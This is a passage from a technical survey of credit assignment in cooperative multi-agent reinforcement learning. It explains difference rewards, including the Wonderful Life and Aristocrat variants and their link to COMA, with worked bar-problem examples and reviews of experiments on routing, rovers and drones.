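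Another approach is to leave out the parts of the shared reward that an agent cannot affect. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how much this reduces variance. The upper bound grows linearly with the number of agents left out, and the lower bound is above zero under stated conditions, which guarantees some reduction. If the omitted parts depend on the agent, however, leaving them out introduces an error that more data will not remove. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) studies agents in a network that learn only from nearby rewards. Its guarantee is an upper bound that includes a fixed error term for the distant rewards each agent ignores, so the actual error may be smaller.

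### Why both properties cannot be perfect

An agent's reward has infinite learnability when the other agents have no influence on it. Such a reward depends only on the agent's own action, so it always ranks the agent's actions in the same order. If the reward is also factored, G must rank those actions in that order too, whatever the other agents do. A reward can therefore be both factored and infinitely learnable only if the agent's best action never depends on what the others do.

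The two-night bar does not meet this condition, because the better night for G depends on how many others have chosen each one. A reward of 1 for the first night and 0 for the second would be perfectly learnable, but it would reward the wrong choice whenever the second night gives a higher G. The same problem arises whenever agents have to coordinate, because the right action for one agent then depends on what the others do.

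Wolpert uses a small example to show that the learnability of a factored reward can have a finite upper limit. An agent has two actions, X and Y, and the other agents are in one of two states. G is higher with X in the first state and with Y in the second. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the two actions have equal weight in the formula. Let a be how much more X earns than Y in the first state, and b how much more Y earns than X in the second. Both are positive if the reward is factored.

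The gap between the expected rewards of the two actions is then |a − b|/2. The order of the actions reverses between the two states, so the reward for at least one action must differ between them. If X earns A more in the first state than in the second, and Y earns B more in the second than in the first, then A + B = a + b. The average variance is (A² + B²)/8, which is at least (a + b)²/16. Learnability is therefore at most 2|a − b|/(a + b), which is less than 2.

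The ceiling depends on how uncertain the agent is about the others' state. It rises from 2 to 6 if one of the two states has probability 0.9, and there is no ceiling if the agent knows the state for certain.

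## Building a difference reward

The team reward contains everything that the other agents do, and much of that has nothing to do with the agent's own choice. A designer can subtract this part. The result is a *difference reward*, which for agent i has the form

g<sub>i</sub>(z) = G(z) − D(z<sub>−i</sub>)

Here z is the list of all the agents' actions, and z<sub>−i</sub> is the same list without agent i's action. D can be any function that does not take agent i's action as an input.

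### Why the subtraction keeps the reward aligned

Take two states z and z′ that differ only in agent i's action. The other agents do the same thing in both, so D has the same value in both, and

g<sub>i</sub>(z) − g<sub>i</sub>(z′) = [G(z) − D(z<sub>−i</sub>)] − [G(z′) − D(z<sub>−i</sub>)] = G(z) − G(z′)

The two changes are equal, so they have the same sign, and the reward is factored.

Because a change in an agent's action changes its difference reward and G by the same amount, the agents are in an exact potential game with G as its potential. If the agent is unsure what the others will do, and its own choice does not influence them, the equality also holds in expectation, so the action with the higher expected difference reward also has the higher expected G.

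Tumer and Wolpert also let the designer multiply the whole expression by a positive number to match its scale to the agent's temperature. Difference rewards usually vary over a narrower range than G. In one set of bar experiments, Wolpert and Tumer got the best results at temperatures of 0.01 to 0.02 with difference rewards and 0.1 to 0.2 with the team reward.

The proof holds for every D, including those that don't make the reward easier to learn from. Setting D to zero gives back the team reward, and a D that falls when G rises would make the reward noisier than G. To make learning easier, the designer needs a D that rises and falls with G when the other agents change their actions, so that the effects of those changes largely cancel when D is subtracted from G.

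### The Wonderful Life reward

One function that follows G closely is G itself, recomputed with the agent's action replaced by a fixed one. This replacement is called *clamping*. If c<sub>i</sub> is the fixed action, the reward is

g<sub>i</sub>(z) = G(z) − G(z<sub>−i</sub>, c<sub>i</sub>)

Wolpert and Tumer named it the Wonderful Life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

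Tumer and Wolpert illustrate clamping with a grid that has a row for each agent and a column for each action. In a system with three actions, an agent that has chosen the third has the row (0, 0, 1). Clamping the agent changes only this row. Replacing it with (0, 0, 0) removes the agent from the system, and replacing it with (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) spreads the agent evenly over the three actions.

In the two-night bar, suppose we clamp the agent to absence. The night it did not attend has the same value in both terms, so it cancels. The difference reward is then the value of the night the agent attended minus the value that night would have had with one fewer visitor.

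Now suppose nine of the other nineteen agents attend one night and ten attend the other. Without the last agent, G would be 0.805.

| The agent joins | G | Equal share | Wonderful Life reward, clamped to absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| the night with nine others | 0.7135 | 0.036 | −0.0913 |
| the night with ten others | 0.7293 | 0.026 | −0.0756 |

Both nights are overcrowded, so another visitor lowers G on either one, and both Wonderful Life rewards are negative. The loss is smaller on the busier night, so choosing it over the other night raises both G and the Wonderful Life reward by 0.016, whereas the equal share falls.

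The same reward also keeps agents at the best split. With 3 agents on the quiet night and 17 on the busy one, an agent on the busy night receives −0.018 and would receive −0.049 by moving, so it stays. The Wonderful Life reward, unlike the equal share, includes the loss that a newcomer causes to the three agents already on the quiet night.

### How much noise the subtraction removes

The subtraction improves the 1999 ratio by shrinking its denominator, because it removes most of the reward's slope with respect to the other agents' actions. The numerator is the same as for the team reward, since the subtracted term does not depend on the agent's own action.

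With ten visitors on each night, G changes at a rate of −0.083 per additional visitor on either night. In the clamped version of G, the rate is −0.100 on the agent's own night, where nine visitors are left, and still −0.083 on the other night. Subtracting the clamped rates from the rates for G gives the difference reward a rate of 0.016 on the agent's own night and exactly zero on the other. The ratio rises from 0.23 for the team reward to 1.65 for the difference reward.

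In the noisy case, each of the other nineteen agents independently picks the first night with probability 0.25. With the 2003 formula, the expected Wonderful Life reward is then −0.080 on the first night and −0.032 on the second. The gap of 0.048 necessarily equals the gap in expected G. But the standard deviation of the reward is 0.073, against 0.142 for G, so the learnability is 0.66 instead of 0.34. By the earlier rule, the agent needs about 12 visits to each night, compared with 47 under G.

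The advantage is much larger with 25 independent copies of the bar. Attendance at the other 24 bars is the same in both terms, so its variation cancels. The learnability of the Wonderful Life reward stays at 0.66, and the agent still needs 12 visits, compared with 1,230 under the team reward. Adding agents that do not interact with this one therefore does not slow its learning under the Wonderful Life reward.

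### The Aristocrat reward

The clamped action is only one possible baseline. Tumer and Wolpert asked which D makes a difference reward as learnable as possible, and found that it is the average of G over the agent's own possible actions, with the others' actions held fixed:

D(z<sub>−i</sub>) = Σ<sub>c</sub> f(c) · G(z<sub>−i</sub>, c)

The weights f(c) are the ones in the learnability formula. The resulting reward is called the Aristocrat utility because it compares what the agent did with the average of what it could have done.

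With two nights and equal weights, the Aristocrat reward is half the amount by which G is higher with the agent's chosen night than with the other night. At the even split, the reward is −0.008 for the night with nine others and +0.008 for the night with ten, again a difference of 0.016.

A short calculation shows why no other D does better. Write w for the others' actions and A(w) for the average of G over the agent's actions. For each action c, G then splits into two parts:

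G(w, c) = A(w) + h(w, c)

The part h is how much better or worse than average the action c is, given w, and it averages to zero over the agent's actions for every w. Any difference reward is therefore

g(w, c) = [A(w) − D(w)] + h(w, c)

The bracket is the same for every action, so it drops out of the gap between two expected rewards, and the numerator of learnability does not depend on D. In the denominator, the average variance is

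Var[A(w) − D(w)] + Σ<sub>c</sub> f(c) · Var[h(w, c)]

The covariance terms cancel because h averages to zero. The second term does not contain D, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when D equals A plus any constant.

This calculation assumes that the distribution of the others' behaviour does not depend on which action the agent takes or which reward the designer gives it. Tumer and Wolpert call the approximations behind their own result "usually benign". The assumption is least safe when the others react quickly to the agent, or when the agent tried one action mostly in early weeks and another mostly in later weeks, after the others had changed.

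The table compares several difference rewards with the team reward in the noisy bar. Only the team reward's figures change when there are 25 bars.

| Reward | Standard deviation | Learnability | Visits to each night needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward, one bar | 0.142 | 0.34 | 47 |
| Team reward, 25 bars | 0.726 | 0.066 | 1,230 |
| Wonderful Life, clamped to absence | 0.073 | 0.66 | 12 |
| Wonderful Life, clamped to one of the nights | 0.068 | 0.71 | 11 |
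| Wonderful Life, clamped to half a visit on each night | 0.049 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Aristocrat | 0.048 | 1.01 | 5 |

### Choosing the clamped action

Clamping to absence makes the reward the agent's marginal contribution to G, which is closely related to the Groves payments used in mechanism design. But the agent in the bar has to attend on one night or the other, so absence is not an option it can learn about. Its reward still includes the good or harm it does by attending at all, which varies with the size of the crowds and accounts for 57 per cent of the reward's variance in the noisy bar.

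Clamping to an average action removes most of this variation. If half a visitor attends each night in the clamped state, the agent's presence counts in both terms, and the reward mainly reflects where the agent went. The Aristocrat reward uses the average of G over the actions, whereas clamping to the average action uses G at the average action. These two values are equal if G is linear in the agent's action and close if G is smooth. At the even split, the average of G is 0.721, and G with half a visitor on each night is 0.717.

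Tumer and Wolpert write that clamping as close as possible to the agent's expected action usually gives far higher learnability than clamping to a null action, and "almost always" a far better G. They call the average action "illegal" because no agent can attend a fraction of each night. This doesn't matter in the bar problem, where x·exp(−x/3) is defined for fractional x, but it is an obstacle when G is defined only for whole choices.

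The designer also needs to know the agent's average action. Wolpert and Tumer reached the average clamp differently, by looking for the factored reward with the best 1999 ratio over the states that the designer cannot predict. To simplify further, they assumed that an agent's actions do not affect the other agents' actions, used the same average for every agent, and guessed that each agent chooses all its actions equally often. They expected this guess to be better early in learning than later, when agents have specialised.

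Clamping an agent's action to a row of zeros does not always remove the agent. Wolpert and colleagues simulated people who each use three of four music formats, and each agent chose by naming the format it would not use. A row of zeros therefore meant that the agent used all four. Clamping the agent to using no formats, which they call essentially the Groves mechanism, gave worse results. Averaged over its possible choices, an agent uses each format three quarters of the time, so using all four is much closer to its average behaviour than using none.

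The average clamp can require more information than clamping to absence. In the seven-night bar problem, Wolpert and Tumer point out that an agent clamped to absence needs to know only the attendance on the night it went. With the average clamp, it needs the attendance on all seven nights, as it does with the team reward. An agent that cannot get this information may do better with the noisier reward from clamping to absence.

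### Actions with later effects

So far each agent has acted once, and G has depended on one list of actions. In a data network or a fleet of rovers, G depends on a whole history, and an agent's action now can change what other agents do later. The subtracted term must then exclude those later effects too.

Suppose agent A chooses X or Y today, and agent B copies A's choice tomorrow. X is worth 1 today and nothing tomorrow, and Y is worth nothing today and 2 tomorrow. G is 1 if A chooses X and 2 if A chooses Y. If we clamp only A's action to "do nothing", which is worth 0, B's copied action stays in both terms of the difference reward and cancels. A's reward is then 1 for X and 0 for Y, so A learns to choose X, which gives the lower G. The proof of factoredness fails here because the subtracted term depends on A's choice through B's action.

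Wolpert and Tumer solve this by clamping the *effect set*, which contains all agent-time pairs whose state would change if agent i's state changed now. The subtracted term then no longer depends on agent i's action, so the reward is factored again. In the example, the effect set includes B's action tomorrow. Clamping both actions to "do nothing" gives A a reward of 1 for X and 2 for Y.

An effect set that is too large keeps the difference reward aligned with the team reward but makes it noisier. If we clamp every agent at every time, the subtracted term is a constant, and the difference reward equals the team reward minus that constant. The designer therefore wants the smallest set that still contains all the effects. If a group of agents all influence the same parts of the system, their effect sets and rewards are nearly identical, so they effectively share a team reward within the group.

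Nobody knows the effect sets exactly in a large system, so designers guess them. They usually take an agent's effect set to be its own sequence of actions, assuming that it has little influence on the other agents. In the example with A and B, that guess gives the wrong reward.

The clamped history does not have to be one that could happen. Wolpert and Tumer stress that computing the reward requires G, the actual history and the effect set, but not working out how the system would have developed from a different start. This is a large advantage because they wanted to avoid modeling the dynamics. The reward therefore does not measure what would have happened without the agent, although it is named after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. If an agent had really been missing, the others would have behaved differently, and the clamped history ignores that.

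### What the designer must know

The construction requires knowing G as a formula or a program, but it doesn't require a model of the dynamics. The designer has to evaluate G at a state that did not occur, and measurements of the real system only cover what happened. If G is known only as a measurement, such as a company's sales, someone has to estimate the subtracted term from data.

The designer must also observe whatever G depends on, except for the terms that cancel in the difference. In the bar problem, clamping an agent to absence leaves only the term for the night that agent attends, and Wolpert and colleagues write that the Wonderful Life reward is often easier to compute than G itself. If G depends on all the agents and does not separate into parts, nothing cancels in advance, and someone must collect the whole state and compute each agent's reward from it.

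The amount of computation also depends on the baseline. With 168 agents and seven nights, calculating the Wonderful Life rewards directly takes one evaluation of G for the actual week and 168 for the clamped versions. The Aristocrat rewards take the same first evaluation plus six per agent, one for each alternative action, which adds 1,008. Clamping to the average action reduces the 1,008 to 168. Wolpert and colleagues used this shortcut in their experiments and weighted all the actions equally.

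### The noise that no baseline can remove

A difference reward subtracts the same amount whichever action the agent takes. It can remove variation that affects all the actions equally, but not variation in how they compare with each other. In the noisy bar, the second night is better for G by 0.048 on average. The second night is better by 0.102 when five other agents are on the first night, and worse by 0.725 when none are. The agent doesn't know which case it is in, and this uncertainty keeps the Aristocrat reward's learnability at 1.01.

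In the two-state example at the end of the previous section, the learnability of any factored reward was at most 2|a − b|/(a + b). The Aristocrat reward reaches this ceiling, since its gap between the two actions is |a − b|/2 and its standard deviation is (a + b)/4.

In other problems, some factored rewards are more learnable than any difference reward. One is the agent's intelligence measured by G, which with two nights is 1 for the better choice and one half for the worse. Its learnability in the noisy bar is 2.3, because the rare weeks when the first night is much better no longer produce extreme values. But it does not reflect how much better one night is than the other. If the other agents pick the first night with probability 0.17 instead of 0.25, the second night is better in 65 per cent of weeks, but the first gives a G that is 0.032 higher on average. An agent rewarded with its intelligence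 will learn to choose the second night, which lowers the expected G, while an agent given any difference reward will learn to choose the first.

For a designer who can compute G, alignment and learnability therefore conflict only among agents that interact. Noise from the rest of the collective no longer forces a tradeoff between them. Among interacting agents, alignment still slows learning. In the noisy bar, an agent needs about five visits to each night with the Aristocrat reward, but only one with the misleading local reward. The agent could learn faster without giving up alignment if it had better information about what the others were going to do.

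## What experiments show about the competing rewards

In theory, agents with local rewards should learn quickly but end up at a poor G. Agents with the team reward should reach a good G, but more slowly as the group grows, and agents with a difference reward should reach it sooner. Wolpert, Tumer and their colleagues ran most of the simulations testing these predictions between 1999 and the mid-2000s.

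### The seven-night bar

Wolpert and colleagues ran the seven-night bar with 168 agents and compared the team reward, the equal share and the Wonderful Life reward clamped to absence. The table covers the version that weights all nights equally. The convergence times are averages over 50 runs, and the values of G for the three rewards are from a typical run. The values for random choice and the best arrangement follow from the formula for G.

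| Reward | G at week 2,000 | Weeks to reach the best G |
|---|---|---|
| Wonderful Life, clamped to absence | 13.05 | under 220 |
| Team reward | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Equal share | 3.25 | never |
| Random choice of night | 3.50 | never |
| Best arrangement | 13.24 | |

The equal-share reward did worse than choosing at random, as it does in the two-night bar. The team reward eventually led to the best arrangement, but only after 6,500 weekly visits, or 125 years.

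In a second version only one night had any value, so the best arrangement put six agents on that night and the other 162 on any others. The team reward then took 1,250 weeks, four to five times as long as the Wonderful Life reward. Wolpert and colleagues also varied the number of agents in this version and measured G at week 2,000. The team reward did well with few agents but worse as the group grew. Group size hardly affected the Wonderful Life reward, and the equal share did poorly at every size.

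By the 1999 formula, the Wonderful Life reward was about 11 times as learnable as the team reward. The formula correctly predicted which reward would be faster, but not by how much. The measured speed-up was about 5 times in one version and more than 30 times in the other. Part of the gap may also come from the settings, because all three rewards used the same learning rate and temperatures, although the team reward tends to need higher temperatures than difference rewards.

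Wolpert and Tumer's 2001 follow-up paper, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, tested other baselines. According to its abstract, the Aristocrat reward and a new variant of the Wonderful Life reward could do significantly better than the original Wonderful Life reward, which had beaten the team reward.

### Routing packets

A conventional router sends each packet along the path it expects to have the least delay for that packet. In effect it follows a local reward, because it ignores the delay that its packets cause for other traffic. *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* (Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, 1999) compared this shortest-path rule with the Wonderful Life reward on two simulated networks, one with seven routers and one with nine. The goal was to minimize the total delay, G. Each agent handled one router's traffic to one destination. Agents with the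 same destination shared a reward, computed by clamping all traffic to that destination to zero.

The learning agents had only local information and predicted the reward for a routing choice from the most similar case in their records. The shortest-path routers had access to the recent load on every router. A third system had the same full information and used the Wonderful Life reward. Over three levels of traffic, with 50 runs at each, shortest-path delays averaged 12.5 per cent above those of this third system, which Wolpert and colleagues treat as the optimum. The learners closed 36 per cent of the gap. In the larger network under heavy traffic, for example, the average delay was 6.94 with shortest paths, 6.82 with the learners and 6.35 with the fully informed Wonderful Life reward.

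At each step the router chose at random between the learner's path and the one the fully informed shortest-path rule would have taken. Wolpert and colleagues describe this as a conservative choice, but it gave the learners some help and meant that the experiment never tested them alone.

The next experiments used networks that suffer from *Braess' paradox*, in which adding a link makes traffic slower for everyone. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011, the online copy of a study from about 2002) includes a network with two routes. Each route passes through one router with a cost of 50 + x per packet and one with a cost of 10x, where x is the load on that router. When three units of traffic split evenly, the cost for each is 51.5 + 15 = 66.5. Adding a link with a cost of 10 + x between the two 10x routers creates a third route. If all three units take it, the cost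 for each rises to 30 + 13 + 30 = 73. None of them will go back, because an old route would now have a cost of at least 80.

The link could have helped, because the average cost is 64.3 with one unit on each of the three routes. In that arrangement, a unit on an old route has a cost of 71 and could lower it to 62 by switching to the new route, but the switch would raise the total for all three units from 193 to 205. Shortest-path routers therefore move away from the best arrangement. Agents learning from the Wonderful Life reward reached an average cost of 64.45.

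The study covers four networks with 5 to 18 routers, with results averaged over 20 runs. It compares costs with and without the added links for 26 combinations of network, cost formula and traffic. Under shortest-path routing, the added links raised the average cost in 18 of the 26 combinations, by about 30 per cent in the worst cases. With the learners, the cost rose in 5, by at most 7.5 per cent.

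The routing learners also had help from a "steering" setting, which replaced some of their decisions with those of a system that knew every load and maximised the Wonderful Life reward directly. The main experiments set it to one half. Without steering, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on the two-route network, but worse on a larger network where many more routers had a choice of path. Their crude lookup method probably limited them there, since even a little steering put them ahead. The routing results are therefore stronger evidence that the difference reward is a good goal than that simple agents can learn from it. Neither study tested the team reward.

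### Search problems

Some of the largest claimed gains come from search problems in which each agent sets one variable. In Tumer and Wolpert's faulty-device problem, each of m measuring devices has a fixed error, and the task is to choose a subset whose errors nearly cancel. One agent per device decides whether to include it, and the agents try to minimise G, the absolute value of the subset's average error. Each run lasted 200 steps, of which the first 20 were random, and each reported value averages 1,000 runs (50 on each of 20 sets of devices).

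With 100 devices, the Aristocrat reward gave the smallest error, and greedy search came second, ahead of the team reward. Greedy search generates a new subset at each step and keeps it if it improves on the best so far. The Aristocrat reward's lead over greedy search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of up to twenty with 1,000 devices.

A larger set of devices offers more ways for errors to cancel. Even a random subset improves, because averaging more errors tends to give a smaller result, and going from 100 devices to 1,000 should cut its error by a factor of about three. Only the Aristocrat reward improved faster than random choice. The team reward, greedy search and the Wonderful Life reward improved at about the random rate, so using a difference reward was not enough for the agents to exploit the additional devices.

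The choice of baseline may be part of the reason. Tumer and Wolpert define the clamped action here as one of the agent's own two moves, so the Wonderful Life reward is always zero for that move and all the noise is in the reward for the other. By the 2003 formula, an agent then needs twice as many trials as with the Aristocrat reward, which is a handicap in 180 steps of learning. But a factor of two does not obviously explain why the gap kept growing with m, and Tumer and Wolpert do not explain it.

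The comparison with greedy search depends on whether one counts steps or evaluations of G. Search evaluates G once per step, or 200 times in a run. Computing the Aristocrat reward for 1,000 agents takes 1,001 evaluations per step, one for the actual subset and one for each agent's alternative. If the search draws its subsets independently at random, its best error is roughly inversely proportional to the number it has tried. With as many evaluations as the agents used, its error would be about a thousand times smaller, far more than the factor of twenty. In this problem the agents' extra evaluations take almost no extra computation, because adding or removing one device changes only two running sums. If each evaluation needed a real trial, greedy search might well reach a lower error.

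In the bin-packing experiment described earlier, 72 per cent of runs that combined the Wonderful Life reward with annealing came within one bin of the best value. The figure was 64 per cent for the Wonderful Life reward alone, and zero for annealing alone and for both versions of the team reward. Extrapolating from a much longer run, Wolpert and colleagues estimate that annealing would need more than 1,000 times as many steps to catch up. They also found that the advantage grew in proportion to the number of items. Because the plain count of bins rarely changes when one item moves, the designers had to reshape G before applying any of the rewards, and all the methods searched with a smoothed version that favours bins that are either full or empty.

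Lawson and Wolpert, in *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures*, tried to program simulated chips whose internal wiring was random and unknown. Each chip had 100 switches and 40 control voltages that could change at each of five time steps, and a separate agent chose each of the 200 settings. The agents had to make the chip add or multiply two 2-bit numbers, and G was the fraction of wrong output bits. Averaged over 1,000 chips, agents trained with the team reward did only slightly better than simulated annealing, and agents trained with the Wonderful Life reward did considerably better than both. On very small chips that had to perform a single logical operation, annealing was good enough and took minutes, whereas the learning agents took hours.

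The Wonderful Life reward here compares the chip's errors with what they would be if one voltage were zero. On a physical chip, this would require testing all 200 alternatives at every step, while the team reward would require testing only the actual settings. Lawson and Wolpert plot the error against simulation time, which does not show the extra testing.

### Rovers and aircraft

In the experiments so far, most agents made one choice at a time and received a reward for it. Tumer and Agogino studied sequences of actions, using simulated rovers that collect tokens on a grid. The rovers move one square at a time, and only the first to reach a token collects it. G is the total value collected.

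A small example shows why a selfish reward, in which each rover counts only its own tokens, fails. One rover can reach either a token worth 5 or a token worth 10, but not both, and the other can reach only the 10. With selfish rewards, the first rover takes the 10 and the second gets nothing, so the total is 10. With the Wonderful Life reward, the first rover receives 0 for taking the 10, because the other rover would have collected it anyway, and 5 for taking the other token. It therefore takes the 5, the second rover takes the 10, and the total is 15.

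Tumer and Agogino compared five rewards by training 40 rovers on a 20 × 20 grid and 100 rovers on a 32 × 32 grid for 1,000 episodes. The rovers learned from a reward at every move, as in Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation. When the valuable tokens lay mostly in one corner, selfish rovers all headed there and did worse than rovers moving at random. Rovers with the team reward did slightly better, but they learned slowly. Rovers with the Aristocrat reward or the Wonderful Life reward clamped to absence did very well, and those with the Wonderful Life reward clamped to an average move were nearly optimal.

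How well the selfish reward worked depended on the map. Selfish rovers did much better when token values rose smoothly towards the corner, because they passed many other good tokens on the way to the best ones. They did poorly again when the tokens lay in scattered patches. The Wonderful Life reward clamped to an average move did well on all three maps.

To see how the rewards scale, Tumer and Agogino varied the number of rovers from 10 to 100 and enlarged the grid and the time limit to keep the task equally difficult. The team reward was only a small handicap with 10 rovers, but its results worsened rapidly as the group grew, while results with the difference rewards changed little.

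The Aristocrat reward did worse here than the best version of the Wonderful Life reward, the reverse of the result in the faulty-device problem. Averaging over every possible path was impractical, so Tumer and Agogino averaged over the moves available at each step and treated them as equally likely. They consider this approximation less severe for the clamped reward, because clamping to any fixed action leaves a reward factored. The Aristocrat reward may lose its advantage in learnability when the average is only roughly estimated.

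Later rover studies replaced reinforcement learning with evolution. In Agogino and Tumer's *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, each rover evolves its own population of neural networks that turn sensor readings into movements, and a score rather than a reward determines which networks survive. In a related chapter, Tumer and Agogino report that scores both aligned with G and sensitive to the rover's own actions beat the global score by up to a factor of four in a noisy, changing environment. The advantage grew with more rovers or noisier sensors.

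Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues write in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* that difference rewards have also produced excellent results in areas including air-traffic control and mobile robots. They add that the subtracted term is often hard to calculate. The NASA simulations avoided this difficulty because a computer could recalculate G at will.

### Tests by other groups

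Almost all of this evidence comes from the people who developed the rewards, who also chose the problems, baselines and learning settings. Most of their agents used simple averages or lookup tables. The results agree with the theory and with one another, but they predate today's much stronger learning methods.

*Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Valianti, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) compares the rewards directly. The researchers work at the University of Cyprus, outside the NASA group. In their simulation, two or four pursuing drones search a 50-by-50-metre square for two intruders, which they can detect only within 5 metres. At each step, G is the number of intruders that at least one pursuer detects. A pursuer's difference reward is G minus what G would be if that pursuer had detected nothing.

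Each drone used Q-learning for 100,000 episodes of 30 steps. Valianti and colleagues then tested the learned behaviour over 1,000 episodes and repeated the experiment 20 times. Their upper baseline is an optimiser that knows the intruders' paths in advance. The table gives the average total detections per episode, the standard deviation, and the average as a percentage of the optimiser's score.

| Pursuers | Team reward | Difference reward | Optimiser with advance knowledge |
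|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.28 ± 2.69 (65%) | 33.96 ± 2.27 (73%) | 46.67 |
| 4 | 37.55 ± 1.98 (80%) | 44.20 ± 0.86 (95%) | 46.65 |

The difference reward's lead grew from about 8 percentage points to 14 when the number of pursuers doubled, which is the direction the theory predicts. But the groups were very small, and two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The experiment also did not test the local reward or the Aristocrat reward, so it shows only that subtracting the clamped term helped.

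Le and Ta make the missing comparison between local and team rewards, although with newer learning methods. In the standard version of their foraging game, agents consistently did better with local rewards than with the team reward. With three agents and four food items on a 15 × 15 grid, every method that used the team reward performed poorly because rewards were too rare to learn from. With four agents and three items, one team-reward method reached the best behaviour, but more slowly and with more variation between runs.

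The local reward lost this advantage where the game required cooperation. Results were also mixed in simulated battles, where the team reward did better in one scenario with 25 units against 30 and the local reward did better in another. Local rewards therefore don't always lead to a tragedy of the commons, as they did in the bar problem. In the standard foraging game, an agent that collects food for itself usually helps the group too, and a faster signal helps more than perfect alignment.

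## When the difference reward cannot be computed or carries no signal

To compute a difference reward, the designer needs the value of G in a state that never occurred. In the simulated bar, this only means evaluating a formula again. A live network may have no such formula, and in a system that develops over many steps, the designer may have to rerun everything once per agent. Even when computed exactly, a difference reward can carry no signal. If a task needs three agents and only one has arrived, removing that agent does not change G, so its difference reward is zero however good its choice was.

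### Systems that would have to run again

Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, consider agents that act once, after which the system evolves by itself and G measures the result. Clamping the effect set, as described earlier, avoids rerunning the system, but it removes none of the team reward's noise if each agent's action eventually influences everything.

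Wolpert and Lawson instead remove only the agent's own contribution to the final state. Suppose the system is linear, so that the final state is a sum of contributions, one per agent, each proportional to that agent's starting action. Write a<sub>i</sub> for agent i's action and c<sub>i</sub> for the list of effects that one unit of this action has on each component of the final state. The clamped final state is then

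final state − a<sub>i</sub> · c<sub>i</sub>

If the final state is (1.5, 1.2) and the first agent's action contributed (1.0, 0.2), the system would have ended at (0.5, 1.0) without that action. The system runs once, and each agent's reward takes one subtraction and one more evaluation of G. But the calculation requires knowing c<sub>i</sub>, which is part of the model of the dynamics that the NASA group had hoped to do without.

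The difference reward is harder to compute in nonlinear systems. If the final state depends on products of two agents' actions, the designer must subtract every product that contains agent i's action, and there are as many of these as there are agents. With arbitrary dynamics and two possible actions each, 50 agents have about 10<sup>15</sup> joint starting states, so Wolpert and Lawson approximate the clamped final state from the slope of the dynamics at the actual starting point, as in a Taylor series.

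The tests of these rewards used 50 agents and a G made up of random interactions between pairs of components. The difference reward beat the team reward under linear and quadratic dynamics. In the Taylor-series test, each agent chose among three moves, so an agent choosing at random would have an average intelligence of 0.67. Agents with the team reward did no better than that.

The same experiments tested agents that could observe only 25 or 75 per cent of the final state. One reward used the full G, broadcast to everyone, in its first term and the observable components in its subtracted term. It was still factored because the subtracted term did not depend on the agent's action, but the two terms no longer matched and much of the noise remained. A second reward used only the observable components in both terms. This lowered its degree of factoredness to about 90 per cent, but with linear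 dynamics it consistently did better than the first. Both did better than a team reward computed from the whole state.

One of the two unaligned rewards lost its advantage when Wolpert and Lawson changed the nonlinear problem so that G had more directions leading down than up. It did worse than every other reward, including the team reward, while the other unaligned reward and the fully observed difference reward still did well.

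### Learning a model of G

If nobody has a formula for G, the designer can train a model on past states and the values of G that followed, and ask the model for the clamped value. What an error in the model does depends on where the model enters the reward. Suppose the agent receives

g<sub>i</sub>(z) = G(z) − D̂(z<sub>−i</sub>)

where G(z) is the measured result and D̂ is the model's estimate of the subtracted term. However wrong D̂ is, it does not depend on the agent's action, so the reward is exactly factored. The error only adds noise. In the noisy two-night bar, the Aristocrat reward has a standard deviation of 0.048. If the estimate of the baseline has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total rises to 0.111, and the agent needs about 29 visits to each night instead of 5. The team reward needs more visits than that even with a single bar, so a crude estimate can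 be worth having, especially in a large system.

If the model supplies both terms of the difference reward, its errors can change how the reward ranks the agent's actions. At the even split in the bar problem, the two nights differ in G by only 0.016. If the model underestimates G for the better night and overestimates it for the worse one, each by a little over 0.008 (about 1 per cent of G), it reverses their order, and the agent learns the wrong choice no matter how many trials it has.

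In *Multiagent Learning with a Noisy Global Reward Signal*, Proper and Tumer trained linear functions and neural networks to model G, either in advance or during learning. Compared with agents that learned directly from G, their agents earned nearly 200 per cent more reward in a bar problem and had 25 per cent lower costs in an air-traffic problem.

Training a model of the whole system requires data about the whole system, so Colby and colleagues instead gave each agent its own small model, trained only on the agent's own state and action and a broadcast value of G. The agent then subtracts from G the value its model gives for a fixed default action. They report up to 98 per cent of the performance of exact difference rewards, and also tested the learned behaviour on physical robots.

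It is not obvious why this works so well. In a problem without states, such as the bar problem, the agent's model is a running average of G for each of its actions, so the number it subtracts does not depend on what the others do that week. By the 2003 formula, subtracting a constant leaves learnability unchanged, so the method cannot cancel the weekly noise as an exact difference reward does. It can remove slow drift, because the running average rises with G as the whole group improves. Without the subtraction, an agent would credit that improvement to whatever action it was taking.

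The published procedure also makes the baseline depend slightly on the agent's action, because the agent updates its model before it computes its reward. In a week when the agent takes the default action, the baseline it subtracts already contains part of that week's G. Computing the reward first would remove this dependence.

### The counterfactual baseline

From about 2017, researchers combined these ideas with deep learning, replacing the simple tables of the NASA experiments with neural networks. Many of these methods train the agents together in a simulator, where a central program has access to everything in the simulation, and then let each agent act on its own observations.

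*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) introduced COMA, the best-known descendant of the difference reward. Each agent has an *actor*, a network that gives the probability of each action. All the agents share a *critic*, a network that estimates Q(s, a), the group's total future reward if the agents take the joint action a in state s. The critic is needed only during training.

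COMA can be derived from the Aristocrat reward in two substitutions. The Aristocrat reward is G minus the average of G over the agent's own actions. Replacing G with Q, and the weights of the average with the agent's current action probabilities π<sub>i</sub>(c), gives

A<sub>i</sub>(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ<sub>c</sub> π<sub>i</sub>(c) · Q(s, a<sub>−i</sub>, c)

where a<sub>−i</sub> is the other agents' actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the relation simply: COMA computes the difference from a learned critic rather than from a model of the environment.

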